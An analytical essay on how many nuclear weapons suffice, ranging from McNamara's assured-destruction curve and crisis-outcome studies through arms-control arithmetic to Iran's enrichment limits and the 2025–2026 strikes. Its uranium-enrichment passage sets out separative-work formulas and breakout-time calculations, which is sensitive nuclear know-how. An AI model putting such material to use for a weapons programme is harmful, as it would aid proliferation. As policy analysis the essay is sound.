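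McNamara's early policy set no limit on how many missiles to buy. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2* reports that in preparing the 1963 budget, he rejected both "minimum deterrence", a small force meant only to threaten cities, and a full first-strike capability. Almost any number of missiles would fit between those two. In 1962 McNamara announced that American forces would aim first at Soviet military targets and spare the cities. Under that plan, each new Soviet missile was another target and so a reason to buy more American missiles.

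He then turned to assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing its first strike. His analysts decided how much of Soviet society the United States had to be able to destroy, calculated how many weapons would have to reach their targets, and added enough to replace those that would fail or be destroyed by the Soviets. The number of cities grows much more slowly than the number of missiles, so the number of weapons required stayed roughly constant.

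### The damage curve

Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the calculation in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). It was based on an assumed Soviet population of 247 million. The last column of the table below gives the additional deaths per additional warhead for each row.

| Delivered warheads (one-megaton equivalent) | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per added warhead |
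|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 32,500 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 17,500 |

Going from 100 warheads to 200 would destroy another 13 percent of Soviet industry. Going from 200 to 400 would destroy another 4 percent, from 400 to 800 another 1 percent, and from 800 to 1,600 nothing more. The gains shrink because Soviet industry was concentrated in a limited number of cities, and the analysts assumed that the first warheads would hit the most valuable ones.

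The figures for deaths level off much less. The first doubling adds 15 million deaths, the next two add 22 million each, and the last adds 20 million. Each doubling takes twice as many warheads as the one before, so the number of deaths per added warhead falls steeply, but total deaths keep rising through the last row of the table. A planner who thought Soviet leaders cared mainly about factories could stop at 200 or 400 warheads. One who believed they would risk losing 74 million people but not 96 million had a reason to go on to 800.

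Enthoven and Smith knew that the stopping point was a choice. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's documentary history of the period, quotes them calling the standard a "judgment" by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. The standard at that point was destroying 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

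The standard had been higher in November 1963, when McNamara set it at destroying 30 percent of the population, half of industry and 150 cities. Early in 1965 he told Congress that destroying a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry would be enough. On the curve above, killing 30 percent takes 400 warheads, while killing 20 percent takes slightly fewer than 200. The lower end of the standard therefore came to require an attack about half as large, yet the planned number of Minuteman missiles hardly changed.

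### How the Pentagon arrived at 1,000 missiles

In 1963, government officials argued over whether the Minuteman force should have 950 missiles or 1,200. A Pentagon paper that August concluded that 1,200 would be adequate and that a larger force would add little usable military power. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* notes that Carl Kaysen, a deputy to the national security adviser, seemed to think 950 could do almost the same job. In a comment that the Office of the Historian later published, one official who reviewed the August paper predicted that Enthoven would respond to criticism by changing the rationale for the figures but not the figures themselves.

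In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Johnson's budget director, Kermit Gordon, thought McNamara's own analysis showed that the need for any missiles beyond 950 was "questionable", and wanted to save $571 million in the next budget. McNamara settled on 1,000. David Halberstam tells a story in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) in which McNamara concedes to President Kennedy that 450 missiles would be enough, but says 950 is the smallest number he can take to Congress without being "murdered".

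Kaufmann was blunter in a 1996 interview, calling assured destruction "a device to try to fend off the Air Force" and "a white lie". General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, said that his planners never targeted cities as such. They kept aiming at military forces, although the attacks would have killed tens of millions of civilians. Assured destruction was therefore a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy, and military planners used a different rule to choose targets.

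The rule still had some use. The diminishing returns were real, and without a rule like it McNamara would have had to argue against each additional missile with generals who could name a target for it. But the damage curve showed only that the 1,200th missile was worth less than the 200th, not how much damage would deter the Soviet government.

### From delivered warheads to purchased ones

The warheads on the curve are those that reach their targets. If half of a force survives a first strike, 80 percent of the survivors work, and 80 percent of those get through the defences, a country needs 1,250 warheads to deliver 400. If only a quarter survive, it needs 2,500. A government can therefore accept a modest requirement for deterrence and still build a very large force if it assumes that few of its warheads would survive a first strike.

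Officials agreed more closely on how many weapons were needed to do enough damage than on how many to buy. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?* reports that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, estimated in 1957 that 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union. Fifteen Polaris submarines could have carried them, but Burke wanted 45, with 720 missiles, to be sure that enough would survive. General Maxwell Taylor, a former head of the army, thought in 1960 that a few hundred missiles were sufficient. Burke's 232 and Taylor's few hundred were in the same range as McNamara's 400.

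McNamara's staff added another safety margin by requiring bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver 400 megatons, so that each could achieve assured destruction on its own (Davis 1973). By McNamara's 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, the alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons with an average yield above one megaton. McNamara said 400 of them would be enough if delivered. He also admitted that American superiority was greater than he had planned or needed, because in 1961 he had prepared for a faster Soviet build-up than the one that occurred.

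The value of an extra missile also depended on where it was based. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget, compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of missile payload. In Minuteman silos it cost $4.5 million to own, but each thousand pounds that survived a heavy Soviet attack cost $62 million. The figures for Polaris, which was based on submarines, were $14.2 million and $31.8 million. If the Soviets could attack the silos effectively, Minuteman therefore cost about twice as much as Polaris for the same surviving payload.

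The same memorandum kept the Minuteman force at 1,000 but recommended fitting some of the missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. By the late 1970s, 550 of them carried three warheads each, and the navy had refitted 31 submarines with missiles that could carry about ten. The number of Minuteman and submarine missiles was still 1,656, but the number of separate targets they could hit had grown from 1,656 to about 7,200, so McNamara's ceiling on missiles no longer limited the force's capacity in the way it once would have.

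### What a damage standard can't establish

The death figures were uncertain. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress, reports estimates of Soviet deaths from about 20 to 40 percent of the population, depending on the assumptions. The historian Lynn Eden showed in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that the Pentagon's usual method counted blast and largely ignored fire. Adding fire, famine and disease would raise the curve and make it flatten at a smaller number of weapons, so leaving them out probably led the analysts to overstate how many weapons they needed.

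An older objection is that no fixed level of damage deters a government that expects worse from doing nothing. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, an early critique of minimum deterrence, used a threshold of 10 million Russian dead. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might expect that if they waited, an American attack would kill far more than that. Striking first could then seem less terrible, even if it were certain to lead to 10 million Russian deaths.

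In *How Much is Enough?* (2010), Keith Payne, who advocates a large and varied American arsenal, took the objection further. He argued that no number of weapons has a predictable link to deterrence, because deterrence depends on an opponent's values, information and willingness to take risks. He is right that the damage curve includes none of these, but his argument applies equally to any larger number. His case for more weapons depends on other purposes, such as reducing the damage if deterrence fails, and needs separate evidence that more weapons would serve them.

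### Jervis's case against superiority

The political scientist Robert Jervis made the most influential argument that extra nuclear weapons lose their political value, first in "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter" (1979) and later in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army or fleet before it could do great harm to the enemy's population, so a stronger military protected its own people. With nuclear missiles, it no longer does, because the losing side can still destroy the winner's cities.

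Jervis argued that once both sides can retaliate after any attack, more warheads don't make either of them safer. A government facing 2,000 surviving warheads is in much the same position as one facing 1,000. The outcome of a crisis then depends on how much each side cares about the issue and how much risk it will run. A state defending what it already has usually cares more than one trying to take it, so mutual vulnerability should favour the status quo, whichever side has the larger arsenal.

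In 1966 the United States had about 930 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had between 310 and 364. Even so, McNamara estimated that if the United States struck first in 1971, Soviet retaliation would kill 28 percent of Americans. He added that a very pessimistic Soviet planner might expect one version of the Soviet missile force to kill fewer than 10 percent of Americans after such a strike. Each government had reason to doubt its own ability to retaliate, so both could keep building long after an outside observer would have called them equally vulnerable.

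In Moscow in July 1974, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and tired of critics who said he was conceding too much in arms talks, asked what in the name of God strategic superiority was when both sides had so many weapons. "What do you do with it?" he said. In 1979 he retracted the remark, saying it had reflected "fatigue and exasperation, not analysis". He now thought that competition was futile if both sides kept the balance, but that if the United States stopped competing, a younger generation of Soviet leaders might work out how to use superiority.

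His two answers are compatible if small differences between large forces are useless but a very large difference is not. Kissinger didn't say how large the difference would have to be to matter, which negotiators needed to know to set a treaty limit.

### Nitze and the balance after an exchange

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the 1972 arms agreements with Moscow, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976 that the best single measure of a missile force was throw-weight, the total payload its missiles can carry. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, and they would use the extra payload to carry more warheads as Soviet engineers learned to fit several to each missile.

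Nitze calculated how much throw-weight each side would have left after the Soviet Union attacked American nuclear forces and the United States struck back at Soviet ones. He found that the ratio had favoured the United States in the early 1960s but was shifting steadily towards the Soviet Union. Suppose the exchange left the Soviet Union with 600 units and the United States with 300. A believer in assured destruction would say that 300 units are plenty to destroy a society, but Nitze argued that an American president in that position could only attack Soviet cities and lose his own in return. Knowing this, the president might give way before the war began.

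The argument also relied on Soviet civil defence. Nitze cited Soviet manuals which claimed that evacuation and shelters could hold deaths to 3 or 4 percent of the population. That is a tenth of what Enthoven's table gives for 800 warheads, and if it were right, Moscow might survive an attack meant to guarantee its destruction. But the claim came from the people responsible for the shelters. At a 1976 U.S. congressional hearing, a committee chairman asked whether the Soviet programme reflected a willingness to fight a nuclear war or a fear of American plans for one. He also asked why, if the Soviets were ahead, the administration wanted to cut its own civil defence budget by about a quarter.

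Nitze's case is strongest if leaders can keep a nuclear war limited and count the forces each side has left between exchanges. If they can't, they would never make the comparison he cared about. His choice of unit also mattered. The United States was behind the Soviet Union in throw-weight but had more than twice as many strategic warheads, so an analyst could declare either country superior by choosing the unit.

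### Appearances and allies

Some American officials thought the number of missiles mattered even if none were ever launched, because other governments believed it mattered. In its annual report for fiscal 1975, the Department of Defense under James Schlesinger treated the plans for using nuclear weapons separately from the size of the force. The department called for "essential equivalence" with the Soviet Union, partly so that nobody would think the United States was weaker.

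The problem was harder because the United States had promised its allies that it would use nuclear weapons, first if necessary, to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. That promise was easier to believe when an American first strike might have disarmed the Soviet Union. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate, keeping the promise meant risking New York to defend Hamburg. A visible American advantage might reassure the West German government and keep it from building its own bomb, while a visible deficit might push it to build one.

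Jervis accepted that such beliefs could have effects. If everyone thinks the side with more missiles will stand firm, the side with fewer may give way. But he thought American officials helped create the belief by complaining about it. Such beliefs also provide no stable target, since observers can shift their attention from missiles to warheads or throw-weight whenever the two sides become equal on one count. They also leave open whether 5 percent fewer warheads would alarm an ally at all, or whether allies pay more attention to troops stationed on their territory.

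### Counting nuclear crises

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tried to settle the matter with data. His theory starts from the same picture of a crisis as Jervis's, a contest in taking risks. Suppose a government can concede and get nothing, or stand firm. Standing firm wins a prize worth V unless war breaks out, which costs D and has a probability of p. The government should stand firm as long as

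p < V / (V + D).

If a war would be a hundred times as bad as the prize is good, the government should accept a risk of war of up to 1 percent. Nuclear superiority reduces the harm the government would suffer in a war, because the enemy has fewer weapons to retaliate with, so the government can accept a higher risk.

In Enthoven's table, halving an attack from 800 warheads to 400 reduces deaths by about 23 percent, which raises the acceptable risk from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent. Doubling the value of the prize raises it to 2 percent, so on these numbers, caring twice as much raises the acceptable risk more than halving the enemy's deliverable arsenal does. Jervis could accept this result. But a small advantage would be decisive if each government knew the other's limit exactly, because the one willing to run a 1.3 percent risk would always outlast the one that stopped at 1 percent. When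 governments can only guess at each other's stakes, those guesses matter more than the difference in warheads.

Kroenig divided 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001 into pairs of opponents and counted each pair twice, once from each side, which gave 52 observations. He recorded whether each state had more warheads than its opponent and whether it achieved its basic goals. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, he reports that the state with more warheads was over ten times as likely to succeed as its opponent.

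The effect is much larger than the simple risk calculation predicts, unless governments know each other's limits very well. Other advantages may contribute to it, since the United States was the superior side in many of the crises and was also rich and had strong conventional forces. Counting each pair twice also gives less information than 52 separate crises would, because one side's success often means the other's failure. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, re-examined the result and attributed the advantage to having forces that can survive an attack, which would support Jervis more than Kroenig.

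The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows why regression results don't settle the argument. The United States had many times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his missiles. Nitze, who advised Kennedy during the crisis, thought nuclear superiority had mattered. In 1982 McNamara and five other former officials wrote that it had not been critical and that American conventional superiority in the Caribbean had been. The crisis is recorded in the data as an American success whichever view is right.

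### Why another data set points the other way

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a contrary conclusion in the same issue of *International Organization*. In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail", they examined more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to change its behaviour or give something up. Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded about a fifth of the time, while those by states without nuclear weapons succeeded about a third of the time. Having more nuclear weapons than the target didn't reliably help either.

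They attributed this to the limited use of nuclear weapons for seizing things. A state that wants a province can send tanks to take it, but a nuclear weapon would destroy the province it wants. Using one for a modest gain would also bring severe international consequences. The target can therefore doubt a nuclear threat, however large the arsenal.

Kroenig (2013) criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's work in an online exchange, and they criticized his, but much of their disagreement arises because the two studies mostly count different events. Kroenig includes only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, while Sechser and Fuhrmann include many threats against targets that had none. Sechser and Fuhrmann also count only demands that the other side give something up, whereas Kroenig counts a crisis as a success whenever a state gets what it wants, including by holding its position.

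In 1958 the Soviet Union, then the weaker nuclear power, demanded that the United States and its allies leave West Berlin, and they stayed. A list of crises can count this as a success for nuclear superiority, while a list of coercive threats counts it as a nuclear power's failure to get what it demanded. Both are correct, and together they suggest that nuclear weapons are more useful for keeping what a state already has than for taking something from another state.

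Neither list is a random sample. A state that expects to lose a crisis may give way before the crisis begins, and a state with a large arsenal may make more ambitious demands, which fail more often. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* finds little sign that nuclear superiority stops opponents from starting crises. This fits poorly with Kroenig's argument, because an opponent that expected to lose should not have started one.

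*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), by Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, gives a reason to expect conflicting results. The balance of forces should matter in crises where leaders have an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and a fair chance of controlling what follows. It should matter less where nobody gains by going first or where events could escape control. Results averaged across all crises may therefore not describe any of them well.

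Like the tallies of naval wars and battles, both studies mostly measure which side has more, or whether a side has any, so they can't show what happens when a country with 1,500 warheads adds another 150.

### Russia and China together

American governments now face the question of whether China's buildup requires them to deploy more nuclear weapons. China had a few hundred warheads for decades, but the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. In October 2023, Congress's bipartisan Strategic Posture Commission concluded that the planned modernization of American forces was necessary but would not be enough. It wanted the United States to be able to deter Russia and China at once, in case they attacked together or one took advantage of an American war with the other. The commission gave no target number, but recommended preparing to load reserve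 warheads onto existing missiles and planning for more bombers and submarines.

Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued in *Foreign Affairs* the same month that the existing arsenal could deter both countries. They attributed the demand for more weapons mainly to the plan to attack Chinese nuclear forces. China has built about 320 new silos for long-range missiles. Assigning two warheads to each would take 640, or 41 percent of the warheads the United States could then deploy under its treaty with Russia. They also expected China to answer an American build-up with more silos, and the United States would need two more warheads for each.

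The commission's supporters can reply that a president would want to destroy as many of those missiles as possible in a war, and that allies in Asia might doubt the United States if it stopped trying to be able to do so. Whether the additional warheads would save many lives depends on how many Chinese missiles would survive and how much damage the survivors could do. Enthoven's curve suggests they would not save many if China has hundreds of warheads, since the first hundred or so do most of the damage.

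Today's arsenal does not clearly pass McNamara's test, because his figure of 400 was in equivalent megatons. Most American submarine warheads now have a yield of about 90 kilotons, and by the usual conversion (yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds) each counts as a fifth of an equivalent megaton. Delivering 400 equivalent megatons against one opponent would therefore take 2,000 of them. The case for sufficiency today relies on a much lower standard. Payne quotes one version, which he rejects, that ten to a hundred survivable warheads should deter any rational leader. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from McNamara's curve.

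Three nuclear powers cannot all have parity if each must match the other two combined. Let A, B and C be the sizes of the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. The United States would need A = B + C and Russia would need B = A + C, which can both be true only if C is zero. At least one country would therefore always have to keep building. Under assured destruction, each country can meet its requirement without making it impossible for the others to meet theirs, provided nobody threatens the forces that would survive an attack.

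New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired during this debate, on 5 February 2026, without a successor. Since 2018 it had restricted each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to stay within the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump declined to extend the treaty and called for a new, modernized one, while Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

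The United States could exceed New START's limits without building new missiles. A Trident submarine missile can carry eight warheads and usually carries four or five, so adding one to each of about 240 missiles would add about 240 warheads. In 2025 Congress also set aside $62 million to reopen missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. Each of the 14 submarines has four of these tubes, and filling all 56 would add roughly another 250 warheads. Without inspections, Russian and Chinese planners can't see how many warheads each missile carries, so a cautious planner would have to assume eight.

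## When a small increase makes a first strike or a bomb possible

An extra warhead adds little for a country that can retaliate after any attack, but it can add a great deal for one that is close to losing that ability. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 95 percent of a country's warheads, and the attacker's defences could stop 16 of those fired in reply. If the country had 1,000 warheads, 50 would survive and 34 would get through. If it had 100, five would survive and the attacker could expect to stop them all.

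The break-even point is 320 warheads, because 5 percent of 320 is 16. A slightly better attack moves that point a long way.

| Warheads before the attack | Arriving if the attack destroys 95% | Arriving if the attack destroys 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 14 |
| 500 | 9 | 0 |
| 320 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The defence matters mainly because the attacker would use it against the warheads its rival had left after a first strike. Against a full attack of 1,000 warheads, it would stop fewer than 2 percent. The rival can therefore reasonably count the 16 interceptors as part of an attack, even if the government that owns them honestly calls them defensive.

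How a country bases its weapons can matter as much as how many it has, because the same average number of surviving warheads can leave an attacker with very different risks. If each of the 100 warheads has a 5 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, five survive on average, and the chance that more than 16 survive is below one in 50,000. If the warheads are instead split evenly among five submarines, each with a 5 percent chance of escaping, the average is still five, but there is a 23 percent chance that at least one submarine escapes. In that case, at least four warheads would get through, and few governments would start a war at that risk.

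### Why cheating gains more at low numbers

Schelling used a similar calculation to question whether cutting missiles always makes war less likely. In his example, a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 200 missiles, the attacker can fire one at each target and leave about 100. To reduce 400 missiles to about 100, it must fire two at each target, or 800 in total. To reduce 800 to about 100, it must fire three at each, or 2,400 in total.

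The number an attacker would have to hide is the number it needs minus the number the treaty allows.

| Limit on each side | Missiles the attacker needs | Missiles it must hide | Missiles it must hide if it can see which targets survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 600 |

The attacker hardly needs to cheat at a limit of 200, but at 800 it would have to hide twice as many missiles as the treaty allows. Small increases therefore matter most when both forces are small, and a deep cut can make a hidden missile more valuable. Schelling thought a ratio of 2 or 3 to 1 might give dominance at low numbers, while it might take 10 to 1 at higher numbers.

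The last column weakens Schelling's case. He assumed that the attacker fires everything at once, or at least can't tell which targets it has missed. An attacker with good satellites could fire a second time at only the targets that survived. It would then need at most two missiles per target, however large the forces were, so higher limits would still help, but much less.

Whether a number of missiles is low also depends on how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. If ten surviving missiles are enough, an attacker facing 200 would have to fire 880, with 680 of them hidden from inspectors. The same treaty limit can therefore be useless or very safe, depending on a judgment about deterrence that inspectors can't check.

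*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, extended the argument to total disarmament. Countries that had given up their weapons could still race to rebuild them, and the race might be more violent because a small lead would matter more. Schelling thought Americans had stayed fairly calm about the first Soviet satellite because they already had so many weapons that one new achievement couldn't upset the balance. He did not present this as a general argument for arms races, and said his missile example was too simplified to support one.

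### Tighter inspection as numbers fall

Supporters of disarmament can reply that inspection could improve as the numbers fall. In Schelling's example, a limit of 250 would force an attacker to hide 100 missiles. That limit is safe if inspectors would reliably find 100 hidden missiles, but if they might miss any number under 400, the limit has to be about 400.

In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* (1983), Henry Kissinger proposed setting missile totals at the lowest number at which nobody could hide a violation large enough to matter. His rule was that better inspection permits smaller numbers, and he thought the total might be as low as 500. The Nixon administration had looked for this minimum in 1969 and 1970, before the first strategic arms agreements.

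Inspection can't make a limit of 200 safe in the example, because the permitted force is already enough for the attack, but protecting the missiles can. If each attacking missile had only one chance in four of destroying its target, an attacker would need about 490 missiles to attack 200, so it would have to hide about 290 above the limit. A deep cut therefore needs weapons that are hard to destroy as well as good inspectors.

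Under a limit of zero, a single weapon is a violation, which makes evidence easier to interpret. But uncertainty about how much material a country made in the past doesn't shrink as the country gives up warheads. If it once made material for 10,000 warheads and its records are off by 1 percent, the missing material would be enough for 100, whether it now declares 5,000 warheads or none.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours reductions, has answered Schelling's point about rearmament. It argues that major powers would disarm only after creating a strong enforcement process, including a swift conventional response to any violation, so they would have less reason to rebuild in a crisis or to panic if a rival did. The argument is consistent, but the Center assumes the hardest part, which is that a conventional army could reach the violator before it had a few usable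 bombs.

Gallagher (2019) argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that analysing stability through force structures and relative numbers once produced useful proposals but now hinders deep reductions more than it helps them. The table above shows why someone might think so, since one can always invent an attack that makes a proposed cut look dangerous, even without evidence that any government wants to carry it out. Still, officials who have to recommend a limit will ask what a rival could do with a hundred hidden missiles, and a proposal for deep cuts needs an answer.

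### Interceptors and multiple warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the combination of attack and defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose its silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The American site has been inactive since 1976, according to a commentary on the protocol.

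In the earlier example, a hundred interceptors would be a strong defence. If each stopped one warhead and an attack had destroyed 95 percent of the enemy's force, the enemy would need to have started with more than 2,000 warheads to land even one. The limit was still low for the arsenals of 1972, because both countries had thousands of warheads, the interceptors were far from perfect, and each defended area had a radius of only 150 kilometres. It would be much higher relative to arsenals of a few hundred warheads.

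Where interceptors were placed also mattered, because those around silos help a country strike back, while those around cities can help it escape retaliation if it strikes first. Schelling had pointed out that a defence with an even chance of saving Chicago was a poor prospect, but one that saved much of the retaliatory force could be enough to deter an attack.

Much of the treaty was meant to keep a country from exceeding the limit quickly. It banned mobile systems and launchers that could reload rapidly or fire several interceptors at once. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because large radars facing inward could have guided a nationwide defence. Large radars take years to build and satellites can see them, so restricting them gave more warning than counting interceptors could.

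The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped make later cuts in offensive weapons possible, because a country facing a growing defence has a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

Multiple warheads created a different danger, which the companion agreement on offensive missiles did nothing to stop. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* lists ceilings of 1,054 land-based missiles for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with no restriction on the warheads each missile could carry.

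Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles, one per silo, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 leaves its enemy with about 20 missiles and itself with none. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can aim two warheads at each silo using only 20 missiles. The enemy is left with about four missiles and the attacker with 80. Adding warheads to each missile therefore gives the advantage to whichever country attacks first, even if neither builds more missiles.

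Arms cuts can make a first strike easier if they raise the ratio of warheads to targets. Kissinger's essay put the existing ratio at slightly under 5 to 1, with about 5,000 Soviet warheads aimed at 1,054 American launchers. The Reagan administration's 1982 proposal would have halved the warheads to 2,500 but put them on no more than 400 launchers, raising the ratio to more than 6 to 1. Kissinger preferred small missiles with one warhead each, so that an attacker would use up at least as many missiles as it destroyed.

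Even a perfect attack on American silos would not have disarmed the United States. Time noted in an earlier article that American missile submarines and bombers vastly outnumbered Soviet ones. The calculations were right about the silos, but the attack would have disarmed the country only if submarines at sea were also vulnerable.

### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent.

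A centrifuge plant splits its feed into an enriched product and depleted leftovers called tails. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU, using a value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the fraction of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the uranium becomes purer in either isotope. If F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, the work is

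W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F).

The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the mass of the feed equals the mass of the product plus the tails (F = P + T). The same balance holds for uranium-235. With natural feed at 0.711 percent uranium-235 and tails at 0.3 percent, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes 218 kilograms of feed and about 193 separative work units (SWU).

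The next table assumes tails of 0.3 percent at every stage. The last two columns are for material containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for one bomb.

| Enrichment level | Share of the work to 90% already done | Uranium needed at this level (kg) | Work remaining (SWU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 0% | 6,060 | 5,360 |
| 3.67% | 64% | 739 | 1,920 |
| 20% | 90% | 126 | 513 |
| 60% | 98% | 42 | 126 |

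Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent, because most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238 while there is still a great deal of it. By 3.67 percent, the plant has only about an eighth of the original material left to process. Changing the tails to 0.2 percent barely alters the shares of the work completed at 3.67, 20 and 60 percent, which become 66, 91 and 98 percent.

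A state in a hurry could also use more material to reduce the enrichment work. If it left tails of 20 percent in the final step from 60 to 90 percent, it would need about 49 kilograms of 60 percent uranium instead of 42, but only half as much work.

### Significant quantities and breakout time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, sets its "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium at 25 kilograms of uranium-235. This is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Inspectors use it to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect and how often to check.

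A bomb with too little material won't work, but the 25-kilogram mark is a convention for locating that threshold, not a physical minimum. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could manage with several times less. A less skilled one might need more.

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce that quantity of weapons-grade uranium if it went as fast as it could. It depends on how much uranium the state has, how enriched it already is, and how much enrichment work the centrifuges can do. It doesn't include the time needed to turn the uranium into metal, build the weapon and fit it to a missile, which could take months or longer.

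### Why the 2015 agreement set three limits

Under the 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, Iran would for 15 years enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride (203 kilograms of uranium). For ten years, it would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. The negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year.

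The formula comes close to that figure. If each centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550. The permitted stock represents about 950 SWU of work already done, so the first bomb needs about 4,410 more. The other rows of the table show what happens if the agreement drops one limit and keeps the other two.

| Limits in force | Time to enrich enough for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Level, stock and centrifuges | 12 months |
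| No limit on stock (739 kg of uranium at 3.67%) | 5 months |
| No limit on centrifuges (20,000 machines) | 3 months |
| No limit on level (203 kg at 20%) | 6 weeks |
| No limit on level (203 kg at 60%) | 10 days |

These times exclude the days or weeks Iran would need to rearrange its centrifuges. They also apply only if Iran uses its declared plants, which is why the agreement added inspections of uranium mines and centrifuge factories.

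Critics objected that the limits would expire. A ten-year limit does postpone the problem, but the delay has some value because it gives other governments more time to respond or negotiate again. The agreement did not last long enough to test the expiry dates. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021.

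By late October 2024 Iran had 182.3 kilograms at that level, according to a confidential IAEA report cited in B1TV's *Raport secret*. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that it didn't mean Iran had one. At 42 kilograms per bomb, Iran had gone from having enough for about four bombs to enough for ten in less than eight months.

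### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*), but Israel began bombing that day and the United States joined in later. Inspectors have never seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is.

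The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports new hits on nuclear facilities, while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports no major strikes on them since June 2025. Both reports can be true if the later strikes were small. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Grossi saw no sign in October 2026 that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites.

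The uranium is harder to account for. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi had said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched stock was still near Isfahan, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported.

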